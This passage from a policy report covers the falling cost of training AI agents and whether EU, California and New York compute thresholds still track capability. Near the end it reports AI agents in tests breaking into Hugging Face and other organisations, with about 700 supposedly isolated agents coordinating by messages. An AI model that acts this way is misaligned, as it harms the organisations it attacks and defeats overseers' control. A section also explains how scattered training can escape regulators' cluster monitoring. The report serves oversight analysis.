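These rates describe compute, so the cost in dollars also depends on hardware prices. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the 4.2 years falls to 3.2. If GPU prices rise by 35% a year, roughly as H100 rental prices did in 2026, the 4.2 years becomes 5.8.

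### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The factor of 3 covers only pre-training, while MIRI's figures include post-training. MIRI also measures catch-up, which is how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing model. That developer can train on text the existing model generated, and the estimate excludes the compute used to train the existing model. Catch-up is the right measure for asking who can reproduce a known capability, but it depends on someone else having reached that capability first.

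The data are also thin. MIRI's analysis takes several score levels on an index of benchmarks and, for each, fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute. The yearly reduction in compute was about 2-fold at one level and 30,000-fold at another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, so Shah withdrew that objection. He agrees that 3-fold is too low, but still thinks the figures overstate catch-up, because newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks and may reason for longer on each question.

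Estimates of how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one can depend heavily on which earlier model is chosen. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as GPT-5 and Grok 4, two closed models from the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 1/11 as much training compute as GPT-5 and about 1/86 as much as Grok 4, though the figures for both closed models are speculative.

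Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall each year has an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, which would put the $1 million price 1.2 to 6.6 years away. Two years is a reasonable central figure for a whole model. But the guess covers all training, and there is too little public data on post-training compute to calculate a reliable rate for agent training alone, so costs may not fall as fast for a team that needs only that part.

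### Four kinds of builder

| Builder | Starts from | Scale of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Its own base model | $5 billion on research compute in 2024 (OpenAI) |
| Developer of open-weight base models | Its own base model | $141–216 million on research compute in a year (MiniMax, Z.ai) |
| Firm that trains open-weight models further | Another developer's large model | Perhaps $50–110 million for Composer 2 (Cursor) |
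| University group or individual | A small open-weight model | Hundreds to thousands of dollars for a run |

The Composer 2 figure is rough. It uses the earlier assumption about the base model's training data, a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour and a utilisation of 13–30%.

Frontier laboratories benefit mainly through better performance, because they could already afford to train any agent that others can. Developers of open-weight models have less money, but efficient designs help them compete. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model that has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token. In its developers' own tests, the model ranks first among five open-weight models on two benchmarks and second on eight more, although three of the other four use 40–55 billion parameters per token.

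University groups and individuals can make real progress on small models. He et al. used 6,000 training examples to raise a 9-billion-parameter coding agent from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. *AgentCPM-Explore* fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent on eight A800 GPUs. The agent reportedly solves 97% of the text-based tasks in GAIA, a test for AI assistants, if a task counts as solved when any of 64 attempts succeeds. It also relies on a separate summariser trained on examples from a much larger model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

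Small teams can often run strong models too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance that the best AI systems had reached a year or less earlier. This comparison covers general performance, so agents that need very long contexts may take longer to reach such hardware.

### What SWE-2 gained and what it inherited

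Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, trained SWE-2 from Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports these scores, with SWE-1.7 as the company's previous model:

| Test | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
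| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

Cognition built SWE-2 from K3, which Moonshot had already put through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition's own training added 4.5 to 5.8 points on each test. On DeepSWE, SWE-2 scored 35.3 points higher than SWE-1.7, but K3 was already 30.8 points ahead before Cognition trained it. On FrontierCode, Cognition's training accounted for 5.8 of the 8 points gained.

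SWE-2 comes close to GPT-6 Astra on two tests and beats it on a third, but solves fewer than half as many tasks as Astra on Terminal-Bench 4. A firm can therefore catch up on some kinds of work by training an open-weight model further, but a large gap remains on others. All the scores come from Cognition, and FrontierCode is its own benchmark. FrontierCode has 100 tasks, so SWE-2's gain over K3 amounts to about six tasks.

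The improvement also took considerable work. Cognition tripled its number of training environments, used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make its graders more reliable, and ran reinforcement learning on a model with trillions of parameters for the first time.

*JFinBench* (2026), another team's test based on Japanese financial certification exams, found a similar gain. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3, which has the same number of parameters. The paper attributes this to post-training, but Moonshot had also changed the attention method, so how much further training contributed is uncertain.

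### How far open-weight models lag

A team that builds on an open-weight model also starts behind the best closed models. In its latest measurement of cyber capabilities, published on 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was 6–7 months behind. Its latest estimate for general capability, from May 2026, was an average lag of four months since January. The gap in scores was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

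Government tests found a similar lag on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by about four months on narrow tasks and seven on longer ones, which are closer to what an autonomous agent has to do. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6–10 months, so the lag has shrunk on its tests, though it has grown slightly on Epoch AI's general index. The US government's CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at its release.

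Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks. If that also held for Epoch AI's index, its four-month gap would become nearly eight months. However, people who run private tests may use outside providers that serve open-weight models poorly, which would exaggerate the gap on those tests.

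### What stays scarce

Most small builders depend on someone else releasing a strong base model. For the example model, pre-training would cost roughly 50 times as much as agent training. A developer can release one model and keep a better one closed. Alibaba, for instance, released the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025 but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through a paid API, which runs the model on Alibaba's own servers. If releases stopped, builders could still use existing models, because downloaded weights can't be recalled, but they would gradually fall behind.

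Environments also stay expensive, because better training algorithms don't reduce the cost of the experts' time needed to build them. Public data can help a small team. He et al. built their coding tasks from an open-source dataset and published the scripts, because they found existing frameworks lacked both data and complete instructions for training coding agents.

Skilled staff may be harder to find than GPUs. Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies can attract top researchers, and that unpublished methods spread mainly when employees change jobs. A small team may be able to rent enough GPUs but have no one who can work out why a training run has become unstable.

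Access to chips is unequal too. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own, which probably gives their internal teams lower costs and earlier access. Other developers compete to rent processors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, rising rental prices could offset some of the savings from better training methods.

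### The cost of running agents

A team pays for a training run once, but for computing power every time someone uses the agent. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3's released configuration uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. All the parameters still have to be in memory, where they would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. That requires at least 18 H100s. Renting three eight-GPU machines for a year at $2.74 per GPU-hour would cost about $576,000, nearly twice the GPU bill for the example training run.

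A team with little work for its agent can pay by the token instead. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and notes that Moonshot didn't offer it as a discount alternative to closed models. At those prices, the average 40-turn bug fix would cost $3.21 if the provider charged in full for rereading the context at every turn, or $0.31 if rereading were free. A million fixes would cost between $310,000 and $3.2 million. Even testing is expensive for a small group, since one standard set of K3 evaluations cost $2,437, about three times as much as one of Xu and colleagues' training runs.

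Training can reduce these costs. Cognition gave each SWE-2 rollout the reward

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the cost of the rollout, and $\lambda_e$ sets how much cost matters at effort level $e$. At medium effort, SWE-2 averaged 53 steps on FrontierCode, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7. It scored higher and cost 81% less per task, even though its base model has almost three times as many parameters.

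Running costs have more effect on how many agents a team can use at once than on whether it can build one. At K3's prices, a team with $1 million could pay for 310,000 to 3.2 million bug fixes, and a company with $5 billion could pay for 5,000 times as many. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep this advantage even where their models have stopped improving, because they can run more copies or run them faster.

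## What cheaper training does to oversight and regulation

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI developers must follow the strictest safety rules. As training methods improve, a developer can build a more capable agent with the same compute, so training compute becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do.

### Why the laws count compute

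The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that models differ too much for a precise list of capabilities. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable measure for now.

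Developers can also calculate compute before they start training. California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the review must aim for. Developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. Compute meets the first two aims well. Outsiders can check it only if the developer publishes enough, as DeepSeek did by giving V4-Pro's active parameters and training tokens. Cursor hasn't published enough about Composer 2, so outsiders have to guess its compute.

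### What the three laws cover

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | All training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | The original run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Same as California |
| Other tests | The Commission can add models below the threshold | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
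| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Status in late November 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and protect it against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* covers what counts toward the compute total.

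The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission asked companies about their safety measures in late August 2026, and that in October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, including some Chinese companies. Such a request doesn't mean a company has broken the rules.

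The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every developer above the threshold to publish basic information about each new model and report critical incidents. Developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on risks from using their models internally. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act before the act took effect, copies most of these requirements. It fines large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

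The laws differ most in how they treat firms that further train someone else's model. In the EU, such a firm normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If it can't know that amount and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

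The two US laws count later training as well as the original run when they measure a model's training compute. But they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A firm that adds a small amount of training to another company's model therefore seems to fall outside them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that firms that only use, host or build applications on others' models aren't covered, but it doesn't list further training as one of those activities.

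### Testing the thresholds with numbers

All the figures in this table are estimates. The Composer rows are again based on the assumption that Moonshot trained the base model on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

| Training | FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompactionRL run, upper limit | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Example run | 5.1 × 10²² | 0.5% | 0.05% |
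| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training, weights only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 9.7% |
| Composer 2 with its base model | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 250% | 25% |
| Composer 2.5 with its base model | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 420% | 42% |

The figure for V4-Pro, 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, is only 3% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and it leaves out attention and post-training. Attention would add about 7% even if every training sequence had been just 4,096 tokens long. Post-training could also make up the 3%, since six runs like the example would be enough and DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists. V4-Pro is therefore probably just above the threshold, but the margin is so small that a different way of counting could put it below.

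The same model is at about a tenth of the US threshold, though *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's reasoning only about three to six months behind the best models. So an open-weight model can come close to the frontier without triggering any duties under either US law.

Cursor would probably count as a provider of Composer 2 under the EU's rule for modified models, which applies when a modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. On the estimate above, Cursor used three times the original compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few modifications to reach one third. The combined compute would also put Composer 2 above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, though both Composer models would still be below 10²⁶ FLOP.

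Most agent training is far below these limits. At the example run's efficiency, a team could spend about $19 million on agent training before reaching a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Much smaller runs can change an agent's abilities. The CompactionRL run raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by 6.6 percentage points using at most 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the total if its processors ran at full speed throughout. A similar run could improve an agent's hacking skills by a comparable amount without reaching any compute threshold.

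A fixed compute threshold gets worse over time in two ways. As companies spend more, it covers models that are no longer exceptional. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. As methods improve, dangerous capabilities also take less compute to reach, so the threshold can miss models that have them. If the compute needed falls tenfold per year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ next year. Raising the threshold would exclude the unexceptional models, but it would also miss more of the dangerous ones.

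The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it had not committed to a change. California's first review is due by 1 January 2027. The state's legislators anticipated the problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

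A compute threshold would become outdated sooner if it also included a minimum cost. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. At 30% utilisation and $2.74 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $257 million. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, that cost would fall below $100 million in under three years, and the bill would then have stopped covering a model trained with the same number of operations.

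New York's original text also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition drops that clause, which would not have covered cheap distillation anyway. Qwen3's developers reported using 1,800 GPU-hours for on-policy distillation, which would cost about $4,900 at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

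### Capability, company size and deployment

A trigger based on capability would measure what regulators care about. The EU already has a version of this, which lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, and the result depends on how the tester runs the test. A threshold of 70% on SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, would have covered Kimi K2.5 in Moonshot's tests but not in Cursor's. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has little reason to get the best possible score, and further training can outdate the result a week after release.

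Company size is easier to check. New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training before it earns anything. In both US laws, revenue only adds duties for developers that have already passed the compute threshold. On the estimate above, Cursor hasn't passed it, so its revenue of $2 billion or more wouldn't bring it under either law.

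Rules could instead apply when someone deploys an agent, for example by giving it access to bank accounts or offering it to a million users. They would then cover a cheap agent in a dangerous job but not a powerful model doing harmless work. However, regulators would have trouble finding people who run downloaded models on their own machines. Such rules can also apply too late, because agents can do harm before they are deployed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test.

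Combining several triggers would probably work better than relying on one. A regulator can use a compute threshold to determine who must notify it before training, and capability tests to determine what the developer must do next. Deployment rules can cover agents that fall below the compute threshold. Even with all three, a regulator would learn little about a private training run that costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

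### Training on scattered machines

Regulators who want to find large training runs can look for large clusters. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 43,000 H100s for three months, which is hard to hide from a cloud company or an electricity supplier. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate sites, because rollouts need much less communication than pre-training.

In ordinary pre-training, all machines combine their gradients after every step, usually within seconds. For the example model, one set of gradients is 60 GB at 16 bits per number, which takes eight minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. In reinforcement learning, a rollout machine downloads 60 GB of new weights only once per update, or every 25 minutes in the example run. It sends back about one megabyte per rollout, enough for the tokens and their probabilities. If the trainer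 accepts slightly stale rollouts, machines can keep generating them while the new weights download.

Prime Intellect has tried both. It pre-trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using up to 14 machines on three continents. The machines exchanged compressed updates only about once every 100 steps, which cut communication roughly 400-fold. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, close to the example run and far below all three thresholds.

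In 2025, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Outside contributors produced the rollouts on their own machines, while a central group of GPUs updated the weights. Sending new weights to all the contributors took about 14 minutes. The company also developed a way to check that contributors had used the right model, so it didn't have to trust their machines.

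Scattered training still has limits. Each site needs enough memory for the whole model and its cache, so a home computer can't help train a model like Kimi K3. Prime Intellect itself used a single cluster of 512 H200s for INTELLECT-3, a larger, 106-billion-parameter model. A team with access to a cluster has little reason to accept slower connections unless scattered GPUs are much cheaper or it wants to avoid attention.

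A run can be hard to monitor because the part that updates the weights can be small. Scaling the example run up to 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 9,700 H100s for 90 days, but only about 3,200 of them would update the weights. The rest could be spread across dozens of places and look like ordinary use of a model. A regulator that looked only for clusters of 5,000 GPUs would miss the run. The example run itself needs about 85 GPUs for updates, which is too few to stand out anywhere.

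### Copying a rival's outputs

A developer can also save compute by training on answers from a competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that models copied this way may lack the original's safeguards and that copying weakens US controls on chip exports. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee that month.

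DeepSeek had earlier faced suspicion over its use of OpenAI's models. In the review correspondence published with its *Nature* paper on R1, it said it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which may contain text that other companies' models wrote.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic holds the account records and the accused companies hold the training data. If each exchange contains 2,000 tokens of output, DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens. That is about as much as Tai and colleagues used to fine-tune one small research agent, and a tiny fraction of the 33 trillion tokens used to train V4-Pro. Training on it could still give a model a valuable skill, but it can't be the source of most of the knowledge in DeepSeek's models. At the same length, MiniMax's alleged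 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens, which is a large dataset for training agents.

Training the example model on those 26 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.05% of the EU threshold. Copying therefore adds little to the compute counted under such rules unless they also include the compute used to train the teacher model, which someone copying through an API usually doesn't know. The company being copied can limit accounts and look for suspicious patterns, but these restrictions can also hinder honest customers and outside researchers.

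### Few builders or many

Those who worry about wide access point out that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to ignore its safeguards. Some of the duties the EU places on developers make little sense after such a release, because published weights don't need guarding against theft and a developer can't report incidents on machines it never sees. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

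Agreements also become harder to enforce when there are more builders. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for outside evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Such an agreement could slow the companies that reach a new capability first. But if the price of that capability falls from $100 million to $1 million in about two years, many builders who never signed will be able to afford it.

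Pilz and colleagues conclude from the same trend that the biggest spenders, who usually reach new capabilities first, can test for dangerous ones and warn others, and that governments can prepare defences before others catch up. A two-year delay is useful if someone fixes vulnerable software in the meantime, but it helps less against threats that nobody knows how to defend against.

The case for wide access to powerful agents is that if only three firms could build them, the owners of those firms, or a government that controlled the firms, would have great influence over everyone else. Open-weight models give customers and smaller countries an alternative. But cheaper training only partly spreads this power, because most small builders still depend on a few companies for base models and chips.

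Large companies also don't always control their own agents. OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

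These incidents show that money and expertise don't guarantee control, but not that small builders are safer. Large laboratories run the most capable models and attract the most scrutiny, while an accident at a small firm might never become public. A small team is also less likely to have staff who can investigate thousands of agent records, or to be legally required to report what they find.

Wider access does help outsiders study these failures. With the weights, a researcher can examine a model's internal activity, retrain it and repeat an experiment exactly, which a paid API rarely allows. Much of the evidence on compaction, staleness and distillation in the earlier sections comes from teams that trained open-weight models. Public funding could let more researchers do this work without requiring the release of the most dangerous models. Besides its rules for large developers, SB 53 calls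 for a plan to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and equitable AI research, but only if the legislature funds it.
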